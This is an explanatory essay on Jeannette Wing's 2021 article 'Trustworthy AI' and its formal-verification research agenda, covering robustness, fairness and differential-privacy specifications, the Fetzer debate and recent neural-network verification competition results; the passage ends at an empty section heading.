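# Jeannette Wing's "Trustworthy AI" (2021) and Its Research Agenda

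## What does Wing's article propose, and what did it build on?

Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* is a review article in the October 2021 issue of Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Wing lists the properties an AI system needs before people should trust it, and sets out a research programme for establishing them. Most of the programme concerns formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case the proof covers, or finding a case where it fails. The article keeps the argument of a shorter preprint with the same title, dated 14 February 2020 (Wing, 2020), and expands it to eight printed pages.

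Wing came to the subject from formal verification. Her 1983 doctoral thesis at MIT was about specifying programs, which means stating precisely what a program must do, and she continued to work on specification and verification at Carnegie Mellon University. From 2007 to 2010 she headed the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of academic computer science in the United States. She worked at Microsoft Research from 2013 to 2017, then moved to Columbia University, where she directed the Data Science Institute and, shortly before the article came out, became executive vice president for research.

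The article opens with four failures. Graffiti on a stop sign led an image classifier to misread it, and a little added noise led another classifier to call a harmless skin lesion malignant. Risk scores in American courts were biased against Black people, and a corporate recruiting tool was biased against women. The first two systems were what Wing calls brittle, and the other two were unfair. None of the four was a language model, but in her keynote slides *Trustworthy AI* (2024), Wing added chatbots that invent references.

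Wing says she wants "to rally the computing community" behind a long-term programme, and she addresses three research communities in particular: trustworthy computing, formal methods (the field that includes formal verification) and AI. She argues that AI needs properties that trustworthy computing had not covered, and that verifying AI systems requires new formal methods, above all because these systems depend on data. She claims only that AI systems "can likely benefit" from formal scrutiny.

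### Trustworthy computing before AI

Trustworthy computing is the effort, in research and industry since about 1999, to make computer systems reliable, safe, secure, private, available and usable. Wing dates its foundations to the National Academies' *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a book about the networks that telephones, electric power and banks had come to depend on. The book's definition of trustworthiness is recorded in the terminology database of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. A trustworthy system does what people require of it, and nothing else, despite disruption in its surroundings, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks. The requirement that it do nothing else is the most demanding, because it covers everything the system could ever do, and nobody can establish that by watching the system work correctly a few thousand times.

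Industry took up the term in January 2002, when Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo titled "Trustworthy computing", which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wanted computing to become as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone, and told employees to put security ahead of new features whenever the two conflicted. Wing connects the memo with an internal white paper and its four pillars of security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. The printed memo instead lists availability, security and privacy, and doesn't mention a white paper. The pillars seem to come from Craig Mundie, a Microsoft executive. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), the security specialist Michael Howard recalls Mundie proposing them in the weeks before the memo, with "business practices" as the fourth. Wing spent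 a sabbatical at Microsoft Research in 2002–2003, where she worked with Howard and others on measuring how exposed different versions of Windows were to attack.

NSF funding took a similar course. According to the programme history in NSF (2009), the foundation started a Trusted Computing programme in fiscal year 2001 with $4–6 million a year and replaced it in 2004 with the larger Cyber Trust. In fiscal 2008, Cyber Trust committed $33 million to 82 new awards, chosen from 399 proposals. Trustworthy Computing replaced Cyber Trust while Wing headed the directorate. She dates the change to 2007, while NSF dates it to fiscal 2009 in its slides. Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace followed in 2011. The programme is now called Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace, and NSF expects to spend $60 million on it in the funding round that closes in January 2027.

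### Thirteen properties

Over two decades of this work, computer scientists arrived at six properties that together make up "trustworthy". Wing keeps all six for AI and adds seven, drawing on the research community around fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The table paraphrases the question she attaches to each property.

| Origin | Property | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy computing | Reliability | Does the system do what it should? |
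| | Safety | Does it avoid doing harm? |
| | Security | How open is it to attack? |
| | Privacy | Does it protect people's identities and data? |
| | Availability | Is it running when someone needs it? |
| | Usability | Can people use it without difficulty? |
| Added for AI | Accuracy | How does its performance on unseen data compare with its performance in training and testing? |
| | Robustness | How much does the outcome shift when the input changes? |
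| | Fairness | Are its outcomes free of bias? |
| | Accountability | Who, or what, answers for the outcome? |
| | Transparency | Can an outsider see how the outcome came about? |
| | Interpretability or explainability | Can someone justify the outcome in terms that a human, or the end user, understands? |
| | Ethics | Did people collect the data ethically, and will they use the outcome ethically? |

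Wing leaves the list open to properties "yet to be identified" and says that its entries overlap. They can also conflict. Machine-learning researchers treat accuracy as the gold standard, but someone who wants a fairer model may have to accept a less accurate one.

Wing names three notions of fairness. Demographic parity requires that two groups receive the favourable outcome at the same rate, equal odds requires that a system make its errors at the same rates in both groups, and individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment. She notes that some notions of fairness are incompatible but does not work through a case. Algebra shows how the first two can conflict. Suppose a recruiting tool accepts a share *t* of the qualified applicants and a share *f* of the unqualified ones. In a group where a share *p* is qualified, the overall acceptance rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).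 Equal odds requires the same *t* and the same *f* in both groups. Demographic parity requires the same overall rate, so (*t* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂) must equal zero. If the groups differ in their share of qualified people, *t* must equal *f*, which means the tool accepts qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. Anyone who wants to prove a hiring system fair therefore has to choose a definition first, on grounds other than mathematics.

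### What formal verification proves

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, and at a billion tests a second it would take more than 580 years to try them all. Formal verification replaces the trials with an argument that covers every input at once. Its basic statement is

M ⊨ P

which reads "M satisfies P". M is the object under examination, either a program or an abstract model of a system. P is the property, which someone has to write down as a specification, a precise statement in logic or mathematics. The symbol ⊨ stands for the claim that P holds of M, and engineers have several kinds of software for establishing it. Model checkers explore every state a system can reach. Theorem provers construct or check a proof line by line, and "satisfiability modulo theories" (SMT) solvers work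 out whether any values could make a set of logical and arithmetical conditions true together. When P does not hold, the search may turn up a counterexample, a specific input or run that violates the property. Engineers often find this as useful as a proof, since it tells them what to repair.

Wing's own example of P is "deadlock free", for a program that uses locks. A lock is a marker that only one program can hold at a time; a program takes it before touching shared data, and any other program that wants it has to wait. Imagine two programs at a bank. Program 1 moves money from account A to account B, so it takes the lock on A, then the lock on B, makes the transfer and releases both. Program 2 moves money the other way and takes the lock on B first. Usually one of them finishes before the other starts. But this run is also possible:

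1. Program 1 takes lock A.
2. Program 2 takes lock B.
3. Program 1 asks for lock B and waits.
4. Program 2 asks for lock A and waits.

Each program now waits forever for the other. Testers could easily miss this, because it happens only if the second program starts in the brief gap between the first program's two requests. A model checker finds it without relying on luck, by checking every possible combination of the two programs' stages. Each program has four stages (no lock, one lock, both locks, finished), and since the two can never hold the same lock at once, only 13 of the 16 combinations can occur. The checker finds the one in which each program holds its first lock and neither can move, and prints the four steps above as a counterexample.

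The fix is for both programs to take lock A before lock B. Twelve combinations are then possible, and in each one either a program can move or both have finished, which proves the system is deadlock free. The proof extends to systems far too large to enumerate, provided the locks are numbered and every program takes them in increasing order. A deadlock would require a circle of programs, each waiting for a lock held by the next and numbered higher than any it holds itself. The lock numbers would then have to keep rising around the circle and still return to the first number, which is impossible.

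There is an assumption hidden in this proof. If the bank later installs a third program that takes lock B before lock A, the deadlock can return, although nobody has changed a line of the two programs in M. Verifiers therefore often write

E, M ⊨ P

which means that M satisfies P given stated assumptions E about the environment in which M runs. Here E would include the condition that every other program takes A before B. In Wing's examples E might be a second process, a model of the operating system around a piece of driver code or, for a self-driving car, the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. A false E does not make the proof invalid. It leaves the proof true of a world other than the one in which the system runs.

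Wing was impressed by the industrial success of SLAM, a Microsoft project that checked device drivers, the small programs Windows uses to operate printers, disks and other hardware. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) attributes 85% of system crashes in Windows XP to driver bugs. Wing was at Microsoft Research when, as she recalls, SLAM showed that formal methods could find such bugs systematically. Chip makers already used these methods, but she considers SLAM the first project to prove their worth for software at industrial scale.

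*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes how SLAM worked. A typical rule required a driver to take and release a lock in strict alternation. SLAM first reduced the driver to a skeleton that kept its branches and loops but only the true-or-false facts that seemed relevant to the rule, then searched every path through the skeleton. If it found a violation, it checked whether the real driver could follow the same path. Suppose a driver takes the lock only if *x* is positive, and later releases it only if *x* is positive. A skeleton without *x* has a path on which the driver releases a lock it never took. No value of *x* allows that path, so SLAM would add the fact "*x* is positive" to the skeleton and search again, this time finding no violation. SLAM also represented the environment E, using simplified, hand-written stand-ins for the parts of Windows that call the driver and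 those that the driver calls.

During the development of Windows 7, the resulting product found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, even though Microsoft ran it after all its other checking tools. It could handle tens of thousands of lines of code but not hundreds of thousands. It also handled only programs that do one thing at a time, so it could not detect the two-lock deadlock. Much of the labour went into writing the rules, which numbered more than 470 by the time of the retrospective. One senior manager complained early on that it took a PhD to write a rule, but interns were later able to do it.

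For AI, Wing takes M to be a machine-learned model and replaces E with D, which stands for assumptions about data. Her central formula is therefore D, M ⊨ P.

### One approach among several

Most of the material that the 2021 version added to the preprint gives context for this formula. Wing surveyed existing tools for verifying robustness, fairness and privacy, and observed that each dealt with only one property. She described company and government efforts, including fairness toolkits from IBM, Google and Microsoft, a Pentagon research programme on explainable AI and a White House executive order of December 2020. She also called for a common logical framework for the whole "laundry list" of properties. Her model is temporal logic, a notation for statements about time that can express both "nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens". Such a framework seems unlikely to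 cover all thirteen properties, since Wing herself says that transparency and ethics may be impossible to formalize, and that verification "will be limited to what can be formalized".

She also states that formal methods are "only one approach". She lists testing, simulation, monitoring of running systems, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis and reviews of code and data as others, and adds that there are societal, policy, legal and ethical problems. Columbia's Data Science Institute held a symposium with a similarly broad agenda from 30 October to 1 November 2019. Wing reports that the participants, who included speakers from industry and researchers in formal methods, security, fairness and machine learning, identified eight areas of research. Two are close to formal verification: techniques for specifying and verifying systems, and ways to build them correctly from the start. The others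 include new kinds of attack, the auditing of AI systems and the influence of machines on human behaviour.

Safety is one of thirteen properties in Wing's scheme, and she defines it only with the question "Does the system do no harm?" She does not discuss loss of human control over AI, a central worry for many people who work on AI safety. Nor does she claim in the article that AI safety consists of verification, though her later talks may have encouraged that reading. The title slide of her 2024 keynote cites a proposal for "guaranteed safe AI", which would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Three listeners' notes on her 2025 lecture *Trustworthy AI* record "Through formal methods!" as the answer to how to achieve trustworthy AI. Those notes are second-hand, however, and Wing's own slides from eight months earlier give the same answer under the words "One Approach".

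## What would it mean to prove that a machine-learned model is trustworthy?

In Wing's formula D, M ⊨ P, the simplest model M is a classifier, a function *f* that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. P, the property to be proved, may be a statement about probabilities. Wing suggests writing D, the assumptions about data, as a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible input, or as a stochastic process, a random mechanism that generates inputs. Tools for verifying P therefore have to handle real numbers and probabilities as well as true-or-false conditions.

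Wing sees two main differences from ordinary verification, the probabilistic nature of models and the role of data, and she thinks the second is perhaps more significant.

### Three properties as formulas

Wing describes her properties in words. Written as formulas, three of them are quite different kinds of statement. Each contains a small number ε that whoever writes the specification has to choose, and ε measures something different in each one.

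Robustness around an input *x* means that, for every input *x*′,

if ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, then *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

In plain terms, no input within distance ε of *x* gets a different label. Researchers usually measure this distance as the largest change to any single number in the input. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, an attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than 0.01. Le and Cao (2026) use this definition in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. The definition does not require the label to be correct, so a classifier that labels every image a cat always satisfies it. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) adds that requirement by replacing *f*(*x*) with the correct label.

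Demographic parity up to ε means that, for people drawn from D,

|Pr[*f*(*x*) = 1, given group *a*] − Pr[*f*(*x*) = 1, given group *b*]| ≤ ε

where 1 is the favourable outcome. If ε is 0.05 and a recruiting tool invites 30% of the men to interview, it must invite between 25% and 35% of the women.

Differential privacy concerns a randomized training procedure *T*. For every two datasets *S* and *S*′ that differ in one person's record, and every set *O* of possible results,

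Pr[*T*(*S*) ∈ *O*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*T*(*S*′) ∈ *O*]

When ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so including one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Anyone who examines the trained model therefore learns very little about whether that person was in the data. Wing describes this as a limit on the difference between probabilities, but the definition limits their ratio. The probabilities come from randomness in training, so differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not the finished model. To express it as D, M ⊨ P, a verifier would have to let M stand for the procedure.

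### Where the probability comes from

Wing writes that the model M is "inherently probabilistic", and repeats this in her 2024 slides for *Trustworthy AI*. One of her reasons, that the labels on the edges of a deep neural network are probabilities, is mistaken. The edges carry weights, which can be any real numbers. A unit with weights 2 and −3 might compute 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ and replace a negative result with zero. This computation is not random, and −3 cannot be a probability. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define a classifier network as a function with constant real parameters, which is the usual definition. Many classifiers end by turning their scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people read these as probabilities, but in exact arithmetic the same input always yields the same numbers.

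Chance enters through the inputs, since nobody knows which will come next, and through training, which involves random choices such as the starting weights. Le and Cao trained ten networks on a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes those choices. Accuracy barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, partly because they stopped every run at the same accuracy threshold. They then counted the test images around which a verifier could prove robustness within five minutes. At one value of ε, the average share was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Ten small networks of one design give only a rough idea of the effect's size, but it seems safe to conclude that a proof about one network does not carry over to another trained the same way, so a retrained network needs a new proof.

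Wing's description fits language models best. The network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random. Even when the software always takes the most likely token, users of a shared server can get different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load, which changes how the server groups requests and therefore how it rounds its arithmetic.

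For such a model, P can be a probability. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove lower and upper bounds on the chance that a response to a given prompt passes a fixed check. Their program explores possible responses, starting with the most likely. Suppose the finished responses that pass carry 70% of the probability, those that fail carry 10%, and the program has not yet resolved the remaining 20%. Then the chance of passing is between 70% and 90%, and further exploration narrows the range.

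Wing is still right that verifiers need methods for real numbers, non-linear functions and distributions. But a robustness proof for an ordinary classifier involves no probability, and a parity proof needs probability because of the data D and the property P. The model M is itself random only in some systems, mainly those that sample their outputs.

### Questions about the data

Wing divides data into available data, which developers use for training and testing, and unseen data, which the model processes once it is in use. She asks how much available data a given property requires. More data generally makes a model more accurate, but it is not clear that it makes a model fairer or more robust. If past recruiters favoured men, a model trained on ten times as many of their decisions will still learn the same preference.

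She also asks how to split the data between training and testing, and whether the split should depend on the property. For parity it probably should. If a test set includes only 20 people from one group and the true acceptance rate is 30%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 points, which is too much to check an ε of 0.05. Le and Cao found a related problem with robustness when they divided their 100 test images into halves. For handwritten digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations above 0.96. For photographs of possible frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so a network's robustness on one half could be a poor guide to its robustness on the other.

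Proving that a model is trustworthy on unseen data requires describing that data before anyone has it. If the data follows a normal distribution, a mean and a variance are enough. Street scenes don't follow a textbook distribution, and Wing notes that describing a real dataset may take thousands of parameters. She suggests probabilistic programming languages, in which people write statistical models as programs, as a possible starting point.

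Wing leaves open what a counterexample would be for a learned model, but the three formulas suggest different answers. For robustness, it is a concrete input. The verifiers described in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) return a proof, a nearby input with a different label, or no verdict. For parity, the violation is a gap between two rates, so no single applicant can be a counterexample. For differential privacy, a counterexample is a pair of datasets and a set of results that is too much more likely under one dataset than the other. Counterexamples are also harder to use with a learned model than with conventional software. An engineer can move a misplaced lock in a driver, but a misread image does not identify a faulty weight. Wing lists three options, which are to fix the model, amend the property, or collect new data for retraining.

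### Every input, or every distribution?

An ordinary proof establishes a statement of the form "for all *x*, P(*x*)". Wing asks what should replace "for all *x*" when the property concerns a learned model. She distinguishes four levels in her 2024 slides for *Trustworthy AI*, and the table sorts her examples by what each one logically requires.

| P has to hold for | Example |
|---|---|
| every input in a stated set | an image whose pixels may each change by at most ε |
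| inputs from one distribution D | demographic parity on the COMPAS data, records of American defendants with risk scores |
| every distribution D in a class C | a recruiting tool that stays fair for populations close to the one in its data; image recognition that survives rotation or darkening |
| every distribution | (Wing does not ask for this) |

Some of the examples can belong in different rows, depending on the claim. A claim about every small rotation of one photograph belongs in the first row, since only the shape of the set has changed. A claim about a whole stream of photographs, all rotated or darkened, belongs in the third row because that stream has a new distribution. The same distinction applies to pixel changes. In the COMPAS example, counting is enough to establish parity on a finite set of records, but a claim about the distribution behind those records requires statistical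 inference.

Wing rejects the last level because a model is only meant to work for distributions that real-world phenomena produce. Requiring fairness at that level would rule out every recruiting tool except those that accept everyone or reject everyone. Suppose a tool accepts at least one possible applicant from group *a* and rejects at least one from group *b*. In a population made up only of applicants identical to those two, the acceptance rates would be 100% for group *a* and 0% for group *b*.

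Wing's rejection does not hold for every property. Differential privacy covers all pairs of neighbouring datasets, however strange, which is why people value it. The right level depends on P, and Wing allows for this in her slides, where she describes the class of distributions as possibly "property-dependent".

Much of the research on verifying neural networks falls in the first row. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as conditions on the input and output, without a distribution. Researchers then prove robustness around chosen inputs. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), proofs of robustness around every input do not scale to networks as large as those proofs can handle, so researchers commonly estimate robustness from a sample. D was supposed to make explicit how results from a sample extend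 to the inputs a model receives in the world.

### Who checks D?

A specification of unseen data rests on assumptions, which Wing points out may be the same ones used to build M. Suppose a company trains a recruiting tool on applicants from two universities and assumes in D that future applicants will resemble them. A proof that the tool is fair under that D could be valid but would not show whether the tool remains fair when the company advertises more widely. Wing calls this reliance on shared assumptions a "seemingly logical deadlock" and compares it with ordinary verification, where engineers also have to assume that E and P are correct and often revise them along the way.

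One response is to validate D separately with statistical methods, such as testing whether data simulated from D resemble real data, or whether small changes to the assumptions change the conclusions. This helps if the checkers use data that the builders did not. But those data still come from the past, so the check can reveal errors in D but cannot show that D will describe future data correctly.

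She also suggests starting with a specification small enough for a person to inspect, then refining it step by step, changing D, M or P as problems appear. She takes the idea from counterexample-guided refinement, the loop SLAM used to add facts to its skeleton of a driver. But SLAM could test each suspected violation against the driver's own code, and there is no such code for checking whether an odd-looking applicant might one day apply. Because D can change, a team whose proof fails can also be tempted to exclude awkward data until the proof succeeds, so someone has to justify each exclusion on other grounds.

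### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more general doubt in the same magazine 33 years earlier. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause events in physical machines. Proof could therefore never guarantee how a program will perform. Ten researchers replied in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that nobody in the field claimed such a guarantee. Fetzer cited as a counterexample the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text.

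Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, also quoted Hoare's sentence, but the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that the quotation omitted four words. Hoare had referred to the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment". With those words restored, the sentence is close to E, M ⊨ P.

Barwise accepted that there is a gap between a mathematical model and the thing it represents, but considered this normal in applied mathematics, which still predicts a great deal. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, took the same view and illustrated it with a program that directs landings at an airport. Whether the program clears a plane only after the previous one has left the runway is a purely mathematical question. Whether the planes land safely depends on sensors, radios and pilots who follow instructions, and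 proving that they will requires a theory of all three.

Barwise's reply matters for Wing's programme because he thought engineers had good models of computers but much worse ones of their surroundings and users. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) had described a warning system whose designers did not foresee radar reflections from the moon. D describes patients, streets and job applicants, so it is one of the models Barwise thought were worse. Models of the machine are still imperfect too. Szász and colleagues point out that proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, while real hardware rounds, and they built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on particular hardware.

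The best reply to Fetzer is that people can check assumptions once they have written them down. Paulson argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that the objection works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. He notes that engineers still test seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, including the code that its proof assumes is correct. Engineers can also monitor assumptions while a system is in use. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, software derived from the verified model raises a flag whenever a simulated car meets a situation that doesn't fit the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adds a fallback controller for such situations.

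This reply is weaker for D than for E. A single event can contradict the assumption that every program takes lock A first, but a monitor has to collect many cases before it can detect that the population of applicants has changed. By then the tool has already decided those cases.

### Tasks, training, logic and parts

Wing also proposes letting the specification depend on the task. A model that finds cars on the road should be robust to a dent in a car's door, but a model that inspects cars at the end of a production line should not be, because it has to detect dents. The same model could therefore be right for one use and wrong for the other, and a general definition of robustness would not be enough to determine which.

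Another approach, called correct-by-construction, is to build P into the model during training instead of checking for it afterwards. Certified training, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* examines, is a current attempt to do this for robustness. For each training image, the software computes bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted changes to the image, then adjusts the weights so that the correct label scores highest even in the worst case. This makes later proofs easier, but they are still needed because the weights are adjusted on training images and the guarantee has to cover other images too. Wing hopes for guarantees over a class of distributions, which again raises the problem of specifying D.

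Wing's common logic for all the properties would have to express very different statements. Temporal logic in its basic form describes one run of a system at a time, while parity compares two groups and differential privacy compares two training sets. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies a probabilistic version of temporal logic to text generation. To keep the problem manageable, the method follows only the most likely tokens at each step, so the result leaves out rare outputs.

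Large systems also call for compositional proof, in which engineers verify the parts separately and derive a property of the whole. Wing asks which properties allow this. Differential privacy does, because two procedures run on the same data with limits ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy ε₁ + ε₂. Demographic parity can fail for the whole system even when every part satisfies it. Suppose a company requires applicants to pass two screens, each of which satisfies parity by passing half of each group. In group *a* the same half passes both times, so 50% get through. In group *b* the second screen passes only those whom the first rejected, so nobody gets through.

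### What cannot be formalized

All of this depends on being able to write P down, and Wing concedes that this may be impossible for transparency and ethics. For these properties, she suggests that law, policy and social norms could provide a context for posing a narrower, formal question.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* treats part of explanation as a robustness problem. A proof can establish which parts of an input can change slightly without changing the label, but finding out whether this helps a patient understand a diagnosis, which is closer to what Wing means by explainability, requires asking the patient. Wadhwa and colleagues face the same difficulty with harmful text. They note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they use a program to label each response, and their bounds are only as good as those labels.

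## How far have such proofs been carried?

Most proofs about neural networks concern robustness or similar limits on a network's output. The simplest method, interval analysis, sends ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. A network with two inputs is enough to show how it works:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Engineers call max(0, ·) a ReLU, and most networks in this field use it. Suppose the network's input is (0.5, 0.3) and its answer is right whenever y ≥ 0. The proof must show that y stays at or above zero when each input changes by up to a given radius. The table shows the ranges through the network for two radii.

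| | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| y | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.2 |

At radius 0.1, y cannot fall below 0.2, which proves the property. At radius 0.2, the lower bound is −0.2 and the proof fails, although the property still holds (the true minimum is 0.2). The bound is loose because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.3, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no input has both values. Interval analysis is still sound because its ranges are never too narrow. Any property it proves therefore holds, but a failed proof doesn't show whether the property holds. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such errors "stupid mistakes" but describes the general approach as effective in practice.

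One remedy is to halve both input ranges. At radius 0.2, this gives four smaller boxes, with lower bounds on y of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4. None is negative, so the proof now succeeds. But the number of boxes doubles with each input range halved. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so halving every range would require 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

Verifiers can also split the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative. In the example, only h₂ needs splitting, since x₁ + x₂ is always positive. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4. Two cases are enough here, but each additional ReLU that needs splitting can double the number of cases.

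A third technique, linear bound propagation, tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, h₂ never rises above the line 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Substituting that line for h₂ gives y ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15, which is at least 0.1 throughout the box. This proves the property without any splitting.

### From five tools to a yearly competition

Wing's 2021 article named several tools. ReluVal and Neurify, both from Columbia, refined intervals to prove robustness and similar properties of ReLU networks. Verisig addressed the safety of physical systems controlled by a neural network, FairSquare addressed the fairness of decision-making programs, and LightDP addressed differential privacy. Wing judged that none of them had reached industrial scale.

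For neural networks, the best record of progress since then is a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Two of ReluVal's developers, Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana, helped create one of α,β-CROWN's methods.

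That is 94%, but the figure is weak evidence about networks in general, because the participants propose the problems and vote on which ones count. The winning team proposed seven of the 24 problem sets in the main track. An old set of 186 problems gives a better idea of progress. The problems are about small networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

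The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties about it, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Three networks for reading traffic signs have fewer than two million parameters each, and no tool proved any of the 45 properties about them, though the winner found 36 counterexamples.

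There is also a theoretical reason to expect hard cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof that verifying such properties is NP-hard, and for ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, because a ReLU can represent each condition. With 1 for true and 0 for false, max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) is zero exactly when "*a* or *b* or not *c*" holds. The problem is also in NP, because once someone guesses which ReLUs are active in a counterexample, only linear conditions remain, and computers can solve those quickly. Unless P equals NP, no method can be fast on every network, but small instances can be easy. One of the competition's problem sets encodes 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, and four tools solved all 100 of its problems.

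One set of problems in the competition uses six image classifiers that certified training had made easier to verify. The best results are on a standard collection of small photographs, with changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. One network labels 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct under every permitted change for 66.0%. A wider version of the network is more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share falls to 60.3%, and the share of problems on which the verifier ran out of time rises from 6.6% to 14.3%. Those timeouts leave the problems undecided, so the wider network could be just as robust.

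When changes of up to 8/255 are allowed, the first design labels 57.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 35.5% are proven to keep their correct label under every allowed change. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of the problems, so a perfect verifier would close very little of the gap. For at least 20% of the test images, the label is correct but some allowed change alters it.

Verifiers can also be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, networks that process images with the architecture used in language models, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers of that set had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so it could hardly expose a false proof. ACT may have a better method, but it received penalties for ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other sets. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require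 verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check.

One problem set, close to Wing's question about changed data, concerns whether a classifier still reads a handwritten digit correctly when the digit is slanted. No simple formula describes all slanted versions of an image, so the designers trained a second network to generate them and attached it to the classifier. Six tools settled all 72 problems. The proofs cover the slants that the generator can produce, so the assumption D is now part of a learned model that someone else has to validate.

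### Language models

The safeNLP problems in VNN-COMP involve two text classifiers. One should recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. Each has about 4,000 parameters and receives 30 numbers per sentence, computed by a much larger language model that the proofs do not cover. For each sentence, the designers generated misspellings and paraphrases, converted them to numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

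The two leading tools settled all 1,080 problems, and the property failed in 662 of them. Either outcome is hard to interpret for actual language. A box may contain points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may never occur in use. A paraphrase that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

This difficulty comes from language itself, because text has no equivalent of the small distance ε used for images. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel is slightly brightened, so a small ε is a reasonable stand-in for "same meaning". But "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by one word and mean different things, while two sentences with the same meaning may share no words. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of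 tokens and changes of meaning.

Without such a model, a verifier would have to cover the prompts themselves. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, and real prompts can be thousands of times longer. The bounds that Wadhwa and colleagues computed for language models avoid this problem by dealing with one prompt at a time. The property to be verified is also hard to state, because people do not agree on a formula for "harmless". They disagree partly because whether an answer is harmless depends on who is asking. For example, a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose.

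Scale is a further obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard tools must hold all of a network's weights and bounds in one processor's memory. They adapt methods for training large models to spread the work over several processors. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about single attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The proofs cover heads in the first two of its twelve layers, on five samples of eight tokens each. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* still predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters, which seems plausible for properties that someone can write down.

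### Fairness when the population changes

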